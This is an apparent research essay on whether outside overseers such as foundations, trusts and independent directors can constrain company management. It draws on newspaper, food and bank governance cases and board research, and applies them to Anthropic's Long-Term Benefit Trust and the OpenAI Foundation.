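Foundation-owned companies don't seem to be less profitable for being patient. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) compared listed companies matched by industry and size, using data from 2001 to 2020, and found that foundation-owned companies performed at least as well as the others. They do not claim that foundation ownership is inherently superior. Several foundations that own companies, including the Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk foundations, helped fund the work. Schröder and Thomsen also cite their own earlier finding that foundation-owned companies do better on environmental and social measures. That finding is more relevant to harm to outsiders, but it does not show whether a foundation would stop a profitable product that experts disagreed about.

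Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 to learn why some foundations do better than others, focusing on how many people sat on both the foundation's board and the company's. Companies with no more than two directors on the foundation's board earned 6.6% a year on their assets, compared with 3.8% for those with more. Profits were highest when shared directors made up some, but no more than a quarter, of the foundation's board. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a small overlap keeps a foundation informed while leaving it free to judge the company for itself.

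They think the gap in profits is too large for the overlap to explain fully, and successful companies may attract more outside directors. But among the 84 companies with usable records from 1998, separation in that year also predicted later profits, which makes it less likely that profits caused the separation. At OpenAI, shared directors make up 82% of the Foundation's board.

Danish law used to require that more than half the directors of some bank-owning foundations also sit on the bank's board. Several of these banks failed during the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations for not being active owners. Denmark removed the requirement in 2011.

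### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, through a holding company. The foundation has 77% of the votes, according to *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*, from the news aggregator Particle News. With that majority it can elect and remove every director except those the employees choose.

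In August 2025 Mike Doustdar became chief executive of the company, which was struggling to revive sales of Wegovy. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the Foundation and had run the company from 2000 to 2016, began attending board meetings as an observer. The two boards then disagreed about how many directors to replace. The company's board wanted to add a few people with particular skills and keep most of its members, while the Foundation wanted a more extensive change, according to the statement quoted in Pharmaceutical Executive (2025).

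On 21 October the company's chair, Helge Lund, announced that the talks had failed and that he, his vice chair and five independent directors would step down at a special shareholders' meeting. The board said it had taken account of the Foundation's "control of the majority of votes". On 14 November shareholders elected Sørensen as chair, along with three other new directors (Novo Nordisk, 2025). One representative of the Foundation's holding company and four directors elected by employees kept their seats.

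Some outside investors objected to the new directors, but their votes could not change the result. Particle News reports that CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, voted against the directors and that the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained.

The Foundation won a dispute over a contestable judgement 24 days after it became public. It didn't have to vote anyone out, because the old directors knew they would lose a vote and left. This is good evidence that a removal right can work as a threat. But the Foundation used it to improve a struggling business, as an ordinary controlling shareholder might have done. Nothing suggests that it wanted the company to give up profit for the sake of outsiders.

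It also brought the Foundation closer to the company it oversees. According to Particle News, Sørensen gave up the chair of the holding company but led both the Foundation and Novo Nordisk after the vote. BioSpace reports that he told investors he planned to stay for two or three years and that this arrangement was "not at all" the governance the Foundation wanted for the future.

### Pennsylvania stops the sale of Hershey

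The Hershey Trust runs a charitable endowment for the Milton Hershey School, which houses and educates children from low-income families. In 2002 it held 31% of the common shares of Hershey Foods, the chocolate maker, and 77% of the votes, according to Convenience Store News' *Hershey Trust Halts Sale*. The trust could therefore choose the company's directors or sell control of the company.

On 25 July 2002 the trust said it was considering a sale. More than half of its endowment was in Hershey shares, and it argued it had a duty to spread the risk. Education Week (2002) reported that former pupils, residents of the town of Hershey and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, opposed the plan almost immediately. The company employed about 6,200 people in the town.

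Fisher asked the Orphans' Court, which supervises charitable trusts, to require its approval for any sale. In September Judge Warren Morgan issued a temporary injunction. The trust's lawyer replied that Fisher's intervention was unprecedented and intruded on the trustees' lawful powers, according to Fox News. The trust appealed, but a higher court upheld the injunction, according to a law journal article by Komoroski.

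The gum maker Wrigley offered about $12 billion, and Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes together offered about $10.2 billion. The Hershey trustees voted 10–7 to abandon the sale. Their spokesman said the decision was financial, because Wrigley was offering partly its own shares, which would not have diversified the endowment enough, and the other bid was too low. He acknowledged that the attorney general's case had been "in the back of people's minds", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Hershey trust decides sale not so sweet*.

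Fisher got what he wanted, whatever decided the vote. Just Food reported that the trust promised in writing not to sell control without the court's approval. In October Judge Morgan also ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt notice of any future plan to sell. OpenAI's agreement with California requires similar notice before the Foundation gives up control, but it does not require a court's approval.

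It is less clear that Fisher protected the people the trust was meant to serve. His main argument was about the town, but the trust's duty was to the school, which might have been safer with a more varied endowment. Fisher was also running for governor that year. The legal scholars Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick later studied Hershey's share price and concluded that the trust's control made the company less efficient. Hansmann and Thomsen object that this conclusion rests on a single event at one company.

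The trust has since used its power to keep Hershey independent. It blocked a combination with Cadbury in 2007 and stopped Hershey from bidding for Cadbury in 2010, according to Fortune (2016). Pennsylvania has also investigated the trust several times over its governance, property purchases, and board members' pay and perks, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports, which suggests that a charity overseeing a company may itself need oversight.

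### The Times and its independent directors

Rupert Murdoch already owned two British newspapers when he agreed to buy *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* in 1981. To get the government's permission, he formally undertook to protect their editorial independence. He could not appoint or dismiss an editor without the approval of a majority of the papers' independent national directors, a small group of public figures. He also needed their consent to sell either paper. The committee that approved the undertakings included Harold Evans, then editor of *The Sunday Times*, according to a statement by Times Newspapers (1981).

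Murdoch soon made Evans editor of *The Times*. Circulation rose by 6.7%, and other journalists named Evans editor of the year, according to Time's *Evans is out in London*. But Evans later testified that he and Murdoch drifted apart because he would not support the government "come what may".

Early in 1982 two of Evans's senior colleagues offered to resign. Murdoch kept them and asked Evans to resign instead, choosing one of the two, Charles Douglas-Home, to replace him. For several days Evans insisted he had not resigned and kept working. The Press (1982) reported that Lord Robens, one of the independent directors, said the directors could do nothing "until somebody presses the button", meaning that Evans had to appeal to them.

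Evans never forced a vote. By 15 March he had resigned, and management asked the directors to approve Douglas-Home as the new editor, according to *Cross Words* in the London Review of Books. The directors approved the appointment but had no say over Evans's departure.

In Parliament John Fraser, an opposition MP, called this a "constructive dismissal", meaning a resignation forced by the employer. The trade secretary, John Biffen, replied that Murdoch had broken none of the conditions on editorial independence and that dismissing an editor was a matter for the independent directors, according to Hansard (1982), the official record of debates. The directors, however, were waiting for Evans to act.

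Decades later, Evans told a public inquiry into the press that he left because of a "vindictive, punitive atmosphere, where every paperclip was challenged", according to *Sir Harold on leaving the Times*. An owner who controls an editor's budget can make the job unbearable without dismissing the editor.

Thirty years later the directors did use their veto. James Harding resigned as editor in December 2012, saying it was clear that Murdoch's company wanted someone new. In January 2013 the directors refused to approve John Witherow, then editor of *The Sunday Times*, as his successor. Ponsford (2013) suggests in *Sir Harold Evans* that they may have feared the owner planned to merge the papers. Management made Witherow "acting" editor, so he ran the paper anyway, and the directors approved him later that year.

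The directors' power ended in 2022, when the government released the company from the undertakings at the company's request. According to Press Gazette, the company no longer had to have independent directors, and it proposed a committee of at least three people to monitor and mediate disputes about independence.

### The Wall Street Journal's special committee

When Murdoch's News Corp. bought Dow Jones, publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, in December 2007, the Bancroft family made a similar safeguard a condition of the sale. A special committee of five outsiders could veto decisions to hire or dismiss the paper's top editors, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *WSJ committee Must Prove Its Mettle* (2008).

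The arrangement was tested within five months. According to a report relayed by Talking Biz News, Robert Thomson, the paper's publisher, and Les Hinton, the new chief executive of Dow Jones, told the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, that they would prefer to choose their own editor. Brauchli resigned on 22 April 2008 and received compensation. The committee heard about it only afterwards.

The committee's members complained that this "failed to meet the letter and the spirit of the agreement". But the agreement did not mention resignations, and the committee decided there was "no practical way to 'unresign' Brauchli", according to Poynter (2011). News Corp. declined to comment. The committee then approved Thomson as Brauchli's replacement. Thomson was one of the two executives who had told Brauchli they wanted someone else.

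In his resignation letter, which Talking Biz News reproduced, Brauchli wrote that his employers had "scrupulously" avoided imposing political or business views on the paper, so the committee may have had little reason to fight for him on grounds of editorial independence. But its veto was supposed to let it examine a dismissal before it happened, and management avoided that examination.

### Reuters gives up a limit in return for a promise

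The news agency Reuters adopted principles of integrity, independence and freedom from bias in 1941. When it listed its shares in 1984, it gave a special Founders Share to a separate company run by trustees. According to Thomson Reuters, this share let the trustees stop anyone from owning more than 15% of Reuters and veto some changes to its constitution. They could not choose its directors or editor.

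The limit mattered when the Canadian company Thomson agreed to combine with Reuters, a deal they completed in 2008. The Thomson family's investment company, Woodbridge, would own far more than 15% of the new group. The trustees could have insisted on the 15% limit, but they agreed to the deal after negotiating two terms. The principles would cover the entire company, with about 60,000 employees, and the trustees would hold a similar Founders Share, according to The Baron, a website for former Reuters staff.

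Thomson acquired Reuters, and the trustees extended the principles to a much larger business but accepted control by one family, which the ownership limit had been designed to prevent. The trustees' present share gives them extra votes if someone else tries to acquire a large stake. The Baron reports that their rights also depend on whether Woodbridge's holding falls below 35%.

The trustees have little to do with daily decisions. There are 14 to 18 of them, and they meet at least twice a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *The Trustees*. Their chairman in 2014, the former Danish foreign minister Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, said they were not a committee that judges complaints and preferred to "maintain a dialogue", according to The Baron's *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014). If this dialogue has prevented interference with the news, there may be no public record of it.

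### Ben & Jerry's loses its independent board

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board to control the brand's social mission, while Unilever ran the business. Unilever also chose the chief executive. It had to consult the board in good faith before replacing one, but the board could not veto Unilever's choice.

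The independent board's most public early fight with Unilever was over Israel. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the brand's Israeli business to a local licensee, which continued the sales. The board sued, but a judge refused to block the transfer, and the parties settled.

In March 2025 the Ben & Jerry's board alleged in court that Unilever had decided to remove the chief executive, David Stever, because of his commitment to the social mission, and had done so without the required consultation. Unilever said it had repeatedly tried to follow the correct process and regretted that the board had made a confidential career discussion public. Stever left, and by December Jochanan Senf was chief executive. No court is known to have ruled on the allegations.

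Unilever was by then separating its ice-cream business into a new company, Magnum, which took over Ben & Jerry's. On 4 November 2025 Magnum told investors, without giving details, that an outside investigation had found that the chair of Ben & Jerry's board, Anuradha Mittal, "no longer meets the criteria" to serve, according to Food Processing's *Magnum Ice Cream Trying to Remove Ben & Jerry’s Chairperson* (2025). Mittal refused to resign and said the effort to remove her was an attempt to undermine the board's authority.

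On 15 December Ben & Jerry's introduced a nine-year limit on directors' service. The limit disqualified Mittal, who had joined the board in 2007 (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), and two of her colleagues, Daryn Dodson and Jennifer Henderson. Senf described the new rules as improvements. By 23 January 2026 six of the eight directors had left, and the two who remained had ties to Magnum or to Unilever, still a major shareholder, according to Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

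The independent board and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation sued Magnum for breach of contract, and Mittal separately sued for defamation, according to an opinion article in Fortune (2026). In August the brand's co-founder Ben Cohen was still accusing Magnum of gutting the board and depriving its charitable arm of money, Fortune (2026) reported. A court could still side with the old directors, but so far Magnum has got what it wanted.

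### The disputes compared

| Dispute | Overseer's right | Did the overseer use it? | How the other side answered | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk, 2025: how many directors to replace | Majority of votes | Yes, mostly as a threat | Seven directors left, and some investors objected | The Foundation |
| Hershey, 2002: sale of control | Majority of votes | Yes, by seeking buyers | The attorney general won an injunction | The attorney general |
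| *The Times*, 1982: departure of Evans | Consent to dismiss or appoint an editor | Only to approve his successor | Murdoch obtained a resignation | Murdoch |
| *The Times*, 2013: appointment of Witherow | The same | Yes, by refusing | Management made him acting editor | Management, after a delay |
| *The Wall Street Journal*, 2008: departure of Brauchli | Consent to dismiss or hire top editors | Only to approve his successor | Management obtained a resignation | News Corp. |
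| Reuters, 2008: merger with Thomson | 15% limit on any holding | Waived in return for other terms | Thomson accepted the terms | Both, in part |
| Ben & Jerry's, 2025: removal of the chief executive | Consultation | The board objected in court | Unilever said it had tried to follow the process | Unilever |
| Ben & Jerry's, 2025–26: eligibility of the chair | Control of the social mission | The board sued | New term limits removed directors | Magnum, so far |

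### Ways around an overseer

A right to approve dismissals is easy to avoid if the owner can persuade someone to resign. This happened to Evans and Brauchli, and Harding's departure from *The Times* followed similar pressure. An agreement could treat a requested resignation as a dismissal and require notice before anyone accepts it. That would give the overseer time to ask questions, though an unhappy editor could still leave.

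The right to approve a successor is harder to avoid, because a newspaper eventually needs an editor. Yet in 1982 and 2008 the overseers approved the owner's choice. If they had refused, they might have won better terms for the new editor, even if they could not bring back the old one. Limiting how long someone can hold a job without approval would be a further safeguard, as the acting appointment in 2013 suggests.

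Pressure on directors to resign can also help an overseer. Novo Nordisk's directors left because the Foundation could outvote them. If Anthropic's trustees need a committee's consent to remove one of their four directors, they could still ask that director to resign. They would then need the committee's approval for a replacement, the same problem Murdoch faced in 2013.

New term limits removed most of the independent directors who disagreed with Magnum and Ben & Jerry's management, so management did not have to defeat the board on any particular question. Term limits are common and often sensible, but these were damaging because they counted years already served and took effect during a dispute with the directors they disqualified. Who can change the eligibility rules therefore matters at any company with an outside overseer.

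### Votes, money and public officials

The Novo Nordisk Foundation had enough votes to get its way without anyone's help. The press trustees and Ben & Jerry's board did not, so they had to rely on the owner's cooperation, a court or a minister. They lost most of their disputes, but there are too few cases to establish that they lost because they lacked votes. The foundations also had their own money, long experience as owners and, at Novo Nordisk, a commercial aim that many investors shared.

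An overseer's funding matters as well as its votes. The Hershey Trust and the Danish foundations have large endowments, so a company's managers can't easily cut off their funds. Cohen's complaint about the charitable arm suggests Ben & Jerry's was more vulnerable to a funding cut. An overseer that depends on the company for staff, lawyers or information may find it hard to keep up a long dispute.

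A public official can block even an overseer that holds most of the votes, as Fisher did at Hershey. But Biffen, who had attached conditions to the sale of *The Times*, saw no reason to intervene, and a later minister removed the conditions. Fisher had the support of a town full of worried workers and was facing an election. The attorneys general who can enforce the OpenAI Foundation's mission might face much weaker public pressure over a disputed safety test.

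The OpenAI Foundation has most of what helped the industrial foundations, including shares, wealth and the power to replace directors. Anthropic's Trust falls between the foundations and the press trustees. It can act without waiting for an appeal, but it has no comparable wealth.

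## Do directors chosen by outsiders decide differently?

Replacing a director changes a company only if the new director votes differently from the old one. There are too few AI developers to test this by comparing them, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary companies, where economists have long studied whether boards with more outside directors make different decisions.

An outside director doesn't work for the company but may not be independent of it. Ordinary shareholders elect nearly all of these directors, so the research mainly tests the effects of independence from management. A few studies cover directors chosen by a government or a company's workers, which is closer to the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

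### Dismissing the chief executive

A dismissal is the clearest sign that a board has opposed management. In *Outside directors and CEO turnover*, Weisbach (1988) compared US companies with mostly outside directors to those with mostly inside directors. Poor performance was more strongly linked to the chief executive's resignation at companies with mostly outside directors. Outside directors may have been more willing to act, and may also have relied more on published results because they knew less about the reasons for them.

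Boards fire only about 2% of Fortune 500 chief executives a year, according to The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011). In *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Taylor (2010) examined whether that is too few. He modelled a board that gradually learns how able its chief executive is and fires the person when the expected gain exceeds the cost. To match the low firing rate, the average board in the model had to act as if a dismissal cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributes most of this to entrenchment, where directors protect the chief executive at shareholders' expense. He estimates that companies would be worth 3% more without it.

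Official dismissals may understate what boards do, because both sides usually prefer to call a departure a retirement. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, therefore ignored the stated reasons. They studied 2,727 departures at large and medium-sized US companies between 1993 and 2011, and assumed that chief executives whose shares had done best left for reasons unrelated to performance. If *P* is the yearly chance of leaving at a given level of performance and *P*₀ is the chance among the best performers, the chance of leaving because of performance is:

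(*P* − *P*₀) ÷ (1 − *P*₀)

The division allows for chief executives who would have left that year anyway. In the worst-performing tenth of companies, 18.7% of chief executives left each year, compared with 7.7% in the best tenth. The formula gives an annual rate of performance-related departures of 12% for the worst tenth and an average of 4.4% for all companies, or 38% of all departures. A second method, which allows for some performance-related departures even among the best companies, raises that share to 55%. Earlier studies had typically classified 13% to 21% of departures as forced.

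Jenter and Lewellen's figures include chief executives who resigned because they were discouraged, so they don't show how often boards acted. The figures do weaken Taylor's case that boards protect chief executives. Boards reacted mainly to performance in the last three or four years and seemed to learn slowly, which doesn't fit the standard model of a board assessing a fixed level of ability. A board that keeps a weak chief executive may be unsure how able that person is.

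After a company's misconduct came to light, or after an activist campaign, a smaller fall in performance was enough to end a chief executive's tenure. Boards can also punish chief executives for events outside the executives' control. Jenter and Kanaan's *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, which examined 1,590 departures from 1993 to 2001, found that a drop in the whole industry's performance from well above average to well below it raised the chance of a forced departure by about 50%.

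Boards therefore respond to results, including results that are partly luck. A board that judges by results will be pleased if a developer releases a risky model, nothing goes wrong and revenue doubles. But directors who are there to prevent a disaster have to judge the decision before they know the result.

### Who chose the directors?

Outside directors may be less independent than they look if the chief executive helped choose them. In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, Shivdasani and Yermack (1999) found that in the mid-1990s, companies with the chief executive on the nominating committee, or with no such committee, appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest than other companies did. Share prices also reacted less favourably to their independent appointees, which suggests that investors expected those directors to be weaker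 monitors.

Chief executives who can get onto a nominating committee probably have more power in other ways, so their place on the committee may not be the cause. Stock exchange rules later reduced their formal role. Ferri, Ou and Wang (2025) found in *Searching for Directors* that search firms had recommended 42% of new independent directors between 2010 and 2019, existing independent directors 29%, and the chief executive or other executives 20%. A chief executive can still influence the first two groups, for example by meeting candidates before the board decides.

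Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, used a broader measure of influence. They called a director "co-opted" if the director joined the board after the chief executive took office:

co-option = co-opted directors ÷ all directors

The sample covered about 1,500 listed US companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were independent, but 47% were co-opted. The link between poor share returns and a chief executive's forced departure was almost two-thirds weaker where co-option was one standard deviation above average, or about 79% of the board, and it nearly disappeared on fully co-opted boards. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also received higher pay, and their companies invested more in buildings and equipment.

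The share of independent directors explained little by itself. Independent directors who had joined under the current chief executive were no tougher than other co-opted directors. But companies responded more strongly to poor performance if they had more independent directors who had hired the chief executive.

Success may explain part of this pattern. Good chief executives last longer, so more directors join during their time, and a board that has seen ten good years has reason to forgive a bad one. When Coles and colleagues removed the effect of time in office, the result held but was less certain. They also counted any chief executive who left before age 60 as forced out, which is a rough measure.

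To get closer to cause and effect, they used the 2002 exchange rules, which required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to appoint new directors for reasons unrelated to the chief executive's performance, and these directors were co-opted by definition. The main results mostly held. But the rules raised independence and co-option at the same companies, so their effects are hard to separate. Bowen (2017), in *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?*, objects to such tests more generally because "legal changes are not equivalent to economic changes". A company can obey the rule by appointing someone who meets the legal definition of independence but still sides with management.

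Anthropic's board would score close to the maximum for co-option, because Dario Amodei has been chief executive since the company began. But when directors joined matters only if the chief executive influences who is chosen, which the Trust is meant to prevent. OpenAI's arrangement looks more like the one Shivdasani and Yermack found to be weak, because Sam Altman has one of the eleven votes on the Foundation board that appoints OpenAI's directors.

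### What a chief executive tells a strict board

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) presents a formal version of the sceptics' worry that a powerful overseer hears less from management. In its model, the board both advises and supervises the chief executive, who decides how much to tell the directors. Better information improves the directors' advice but also makes it easier for them to interfere, which a strict board is more likely to do.

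An example with invented numbers shows how strictness can backfire. Suppose the board's advice on a plan is worth 10 to the chief executive, who would lose 30 if the board blocked the plan. A friendly board blocks one in five of the plans it hears about, and a strict board blocks half.

| Board | Value of advice | Expected loss from being blocked | Does the chief executive tell the board? | Share of plans blocked |
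|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 10 | 6 | Yes | 20% |
| Strict | 10 | 15 | No | 0% |

A friendly board stops more plans because it hears about them, so an overseer that chose the strictest possible directors would make the company less cautious.

The result depends on the chief executive controlling the information. If directors can get test results from staff or from evaluators who work inside the company, management protects itself less by staying silent. A chief executive who hides a plan also risks being caught, as Altman's dismissal in 2023 showed. The result also depends on the directors' advice being valuable to the chief executive. A former engineer may see little to gain from consulting directors who don't understand the technology, and would then tell even a friendly board little.

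*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) also used the 2002 rules, comparing companies that had to add outside directors with companies that already complied. Adding outsiders improved performance where information about the company was easy to obtain and worsened it where information was hard to obtain.

Duchin and colleagues couldn't directly measure how hard it is for outside directors to get information about a company, so they used the forecasts of stock analysts, who also have to judge it from outside. They treated information as hard to get if few analysts followed the company, if the analysts' profit forecasts were far off, or if those forecasts differed widely. In their 2007 draft, which covers 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005, adding outsiders to the board made no difference on average. But a one-standard-deviation increase in outsiders' share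 of the board raised the yearly return on assets by 1.6 percentage points where information was easy to get, and lowered it by 2.2 points where it was hard to get. The published figures may differ.

These effects are large, but Bowen's objection applies here too, because "performance" again means profits and share prices. If outside directors had delayed a profitable product to protect the public, their decision would have counted as a failure.

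A safety-minded director needs to know what a model can do and how its tests went, and employees know far more about this than outsiders do. On safety, a frontier AI developer is therefore probably among the companies where outsiders struggle to get information. The measures above could still make a large listed developer look easy to understand, because many analysts follow it, but those analysts are trying to predict profits.

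Duchin and colleagues distinguish this kind of gap from uncertainty that everyone shares, and an AI developer has both. Staff may know that a model behaved strangely in a test, while nobody knows whether it would do so again after release. A company can close the gap by giving directors the test results and experts to interpret them, but the shared uncertainty will remain, and directors will still have to decide how much risk to accept.

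### Directors chosen by the US Treasury

During the financial crisis, the US government acquired a right somewhat like the Trust's to appoint bank directors. Starting in October 2008, the Treasury put money into 707 banks, mostly in return for preferred shares that paid quarterly dividends. If a bank missed six dividends, the Treasury could appoint up to two voting directors to its board.

Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues (2021) found in *The Carrot and the Stick* that banks tried hard to avoid having outsiders appoint directors to their boards. They grouped banks by how many payments they had already missed and calculated the average number each group missed in the next quarter. The average would be 1 if no bank in the group paid.

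| Payments already missed | Average number missed next quarter |
|---|---|
| One, two or three | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| Four | 0.64 |
| Five | 0.42 |
| Six | 0.77 |

Banks became much more likely to pay just before a sixth missed payment, and tried less hard to pay once they had passed that limit. No other penalty began at that point, so the threat of new directors is the most convincing explanation.

The Treasury carried out the threat at only 16 of the 162 banks that became eligible for a director. Finding suitable people was slow and expensive, and the Treasury mostly chose larger banks. In the deterrence model described earlier, a one-in-ten chance of action deters managers only if they would lose far more than they stand to gain. Paying one dividend was probably a small sacrifice for most banks, but giving up a major product launch would be a much larger one for an AI developer, so the same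 threat might not be enough.

Mücke and colleagues also compared the 16 banks with similar banks in the programme. The two groups had followed similar trends until the directors arrived. Afterwards, profits rose, the share of bad loans fell, and chief executives' pay went down at the 16 banks. But 16 is a small sample, and the Treasury may have picked banks where it expected a director to be useful. The published version, *The carrot and the stick* (2024), says only that the appointments "were associated with" these improvements.

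The dismissal of one bank's chief executive may have frightened those at other banks. Citigroup had changed its board in 2009 after receiving government money, though not under the rule on missed payments. In October 2012 its new chairman, Michael O'Neill, told the chief executive, Vikram Pandit, that he had lost the board's confidence, and Pandit resigned the next day. The number of banks eligible for a Treasury director then began to fall, and more of them repaid the government and left the programme. Ineligible banks showed no such change. Mücke and colleagues conclude that chief executives had realised how much an unfriendly board could harm them, though one event is not enough to rule out other causes.

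This is good evidence that outsiders can influence managers just by being able to appoint a minority of the board. However, the Treasury wanted something easy to measure, and the banks knew exactly when it could act. A trust that objects to a model's safety has no equivalent of the sixth missed payment unless it sets a limit in advance, such as a test result that would lead it to replace directors. The Treasury also wanted the banks to be profitable enough to pay, so its directors didn't have to act against other investors' interests.

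### Directors chosen by workers

Workers' interests often conflict with those of shareholders, and in several European countries workers elect some of the directors. In Germany, a supervisory board appoints and oversees a company's executives. For many years, Germany required all stock corporations to let workers elect at least a third of this board. In August 1994 it dropped the requirement for newly founded stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but kept it for most existing ones.

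Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared companies founded shortly before the reform with companies founded shortly after it. The founders had little chance to plan around the date, so the two groups should have been alike except for the worker directors. The reform didn't affect private limited companies, so the researchers also looked at those founded in the same periods as a check. Any difference caused by the year of founding should have appeared in them too.

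Companies with worker directors had more capital, such as machinery and buildings, than companies without them, and they outsourced less. Wages did not rise relative to what similar workers earned elsewhere, and there was no clear effect on profits. Many economists had expected worker directors to push up wages and deter investment.

A second test comes from Finland, which in 1991 gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees the right to representation on the board or on another body, such as an advisory council. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) compared companies above and below that size before and after the law. Representation slightly raised productivity and companies' chances of survival. It had no effect on how many workers quit, and improved pay, health and job security only slightly, if at all.

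Worker directors changed some decisions but did little to shift money from shareholders to the workers who elected them. They were a minority, so they couldn't force through a pay rise. Unions also already negotiated wages in both countries, which may have left directors little more to gain on pay. Directors could tell executives things that lower-level managers had not passed on, and help explain the company's plans to the workforce, which may be why investment and productivity rose.

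If directors chosen by the Trust have similar influence, they will be most useful when management has missed or underestimated a danger, and less useful when management understands the danger but wants to go ahead because the release is worth billions. The Trust alone can fill a somewhat larger minority of seats than the German workers held, but its directors can tell the board less about the company because they don't work there every day.

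### A director who breaks ties

One extra vote can matter more than several minority seats when a board is evenly divided. Such boards are common in start-ups backed by venture capital funds, which invest in return for shares and board seats. Often the founders choose some directors, the investors choose an equal number, and the two sides agree on an independent director who holds the deciding vote.

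Venture investors usually get their money back first when a company is sold, so they may prefer a safe early sale, while founders may get little from such a sale and prefer to gamble on growth. Whichever side controls the board could exploit the other.

In *Independent Directors and Shared Board Control in Venture Finance*, Broughman (2013) argues that the independent director acts as an arbitrator between founders and investors. Neither side can win alone, so each must propose something a neutral person would accept. The founders give up their most reckless plans, and the investors stop demanding a sale at a low price. The independent director may seldom have to decide anything, because the two sides compromise first. Investors also become willing to fund companies they would otherwise have avoided.

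Broughman's argument rests mainly on a theoretical model, so it explains more about how a tie-breaking director could help than about how often one does. It also depends on that director being neutral. Some may lean towards investors, because a venture fund sits on many boards and can offer a friendly director another seat, which most founders can't do.

Anthropic's seventh, shared seat could work the same way. If the Trust's directors wanted a release delayed by two months and the founders wanted no delay, both would have reason to propose something the seventh director would find sensible, such as three weeks of specific tests. But an arbitrator is likely to favour moderate positions, and the evidence might occasionally justify an extreme one, such as not releasing the model at all.

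### Studying rare disasters

Nearly all of this research measures profits, pay, investment or executive turnover. These outcomes reflect the original purpose of independent directors. Gordon (2008) writes that in the United States such directors complement "an economy of firms directed to maximize shareholder value". A board could be excellent at replacing weak executives and still approve an AI model that endangers people who own no shares.

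Studying disasters directly would require far more data than anyone will have. Suppose a developer with an ordinary board has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year (*p*₁), and directors chosen by a trust halve it to 0.5% (*p*₂). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly this many company-years of each kind:

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

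The answer is about 4,700. With five developers of each kind, the study would take more than 900 years. Even this estimate assumes that the developers differ only in their boards and that the technology stays equally dangerous throughout.

A long period without a disaster therefore can't show that a trust is working. A developer with an ordinary board would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 95% for a developer with better directors. Researchers will have to study much earlier decisions, such as whether directors asked for another test, what they learned from it, and whether they then delayed a release that management wanted.

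## What the overseers at Anthropic and OpenAI have done so far

There is no public record that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has ever removed a director, or that the OpenAI Foundation has removed one since the company restructured in October 2025. Neither body is known to have opposed management in public. Anthropic's trustees have chosen four directors and left a seat empty for months after one of them resigned. OpenAI's safety committee has formally asked for two delays.

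Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own announcements, which are reliable about names and dates but rarely mention disagreements. Sworn testimony is better evidence of what happened in private. Some of what outsiders believe is only inference. An overseer's action is evidence of its power only if management wanted something else. If the two agreed, the company would probably have done the same thing without an overseer.

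### The directors the Trust chose

| Director | Background | Joined Anthropic's board | Evidence that the Trust chose him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Software entrepreneur | About 2024 (left in May 2026) | Statement by the Trust's chair |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Anthropic's announcement |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | February 2026 | Inference |
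| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | Anthropic's announcement |

Liddell is the only one whose link to the Trust is in doubt. Loops points out that Anthropic did not say who appointed him, and infers by elimination that the Trust did. This is probably right. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees were now a majority, which meant at least four of the seven directors. If ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei and investors elected Yasmin Razavi, as loops believes, Liddell must have been one of the four.

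Popular AI dates Narasimhan's appointment to 14 April 2026. Anthropic had promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, so it met its deadline more than a year early. But Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, which ended the Trust's majority after less than seven weeks.

Kreps's departure left six directors, three of whom the Trust had chosen. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break ties under the charter then in force, so his side would have won if the directors had split according to who elected them. The trustees had not replaced Kreps by 7 October, more than four months later. Anthropic's registration statement, filed later that month, says the Trust's directors "together will constitute a majority of the authorized members" of the board, a count that includes vacant seats.

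The delay may have had a good reason, since few people are qualified for the job and some candidates may have wanted to wait until Anthropic had listed its shares. But before the listing, the trustees could apparently fill all four seats themselves, unless the unpublished Voting Agreement limited their choice. They now seem to need the consent of the board's nominating committee for one of the four, and HeadTopics expects the founders to control that committee. If the trustees did not appoint a fourth director before the listing, they gave the founders a chance to block their choice.

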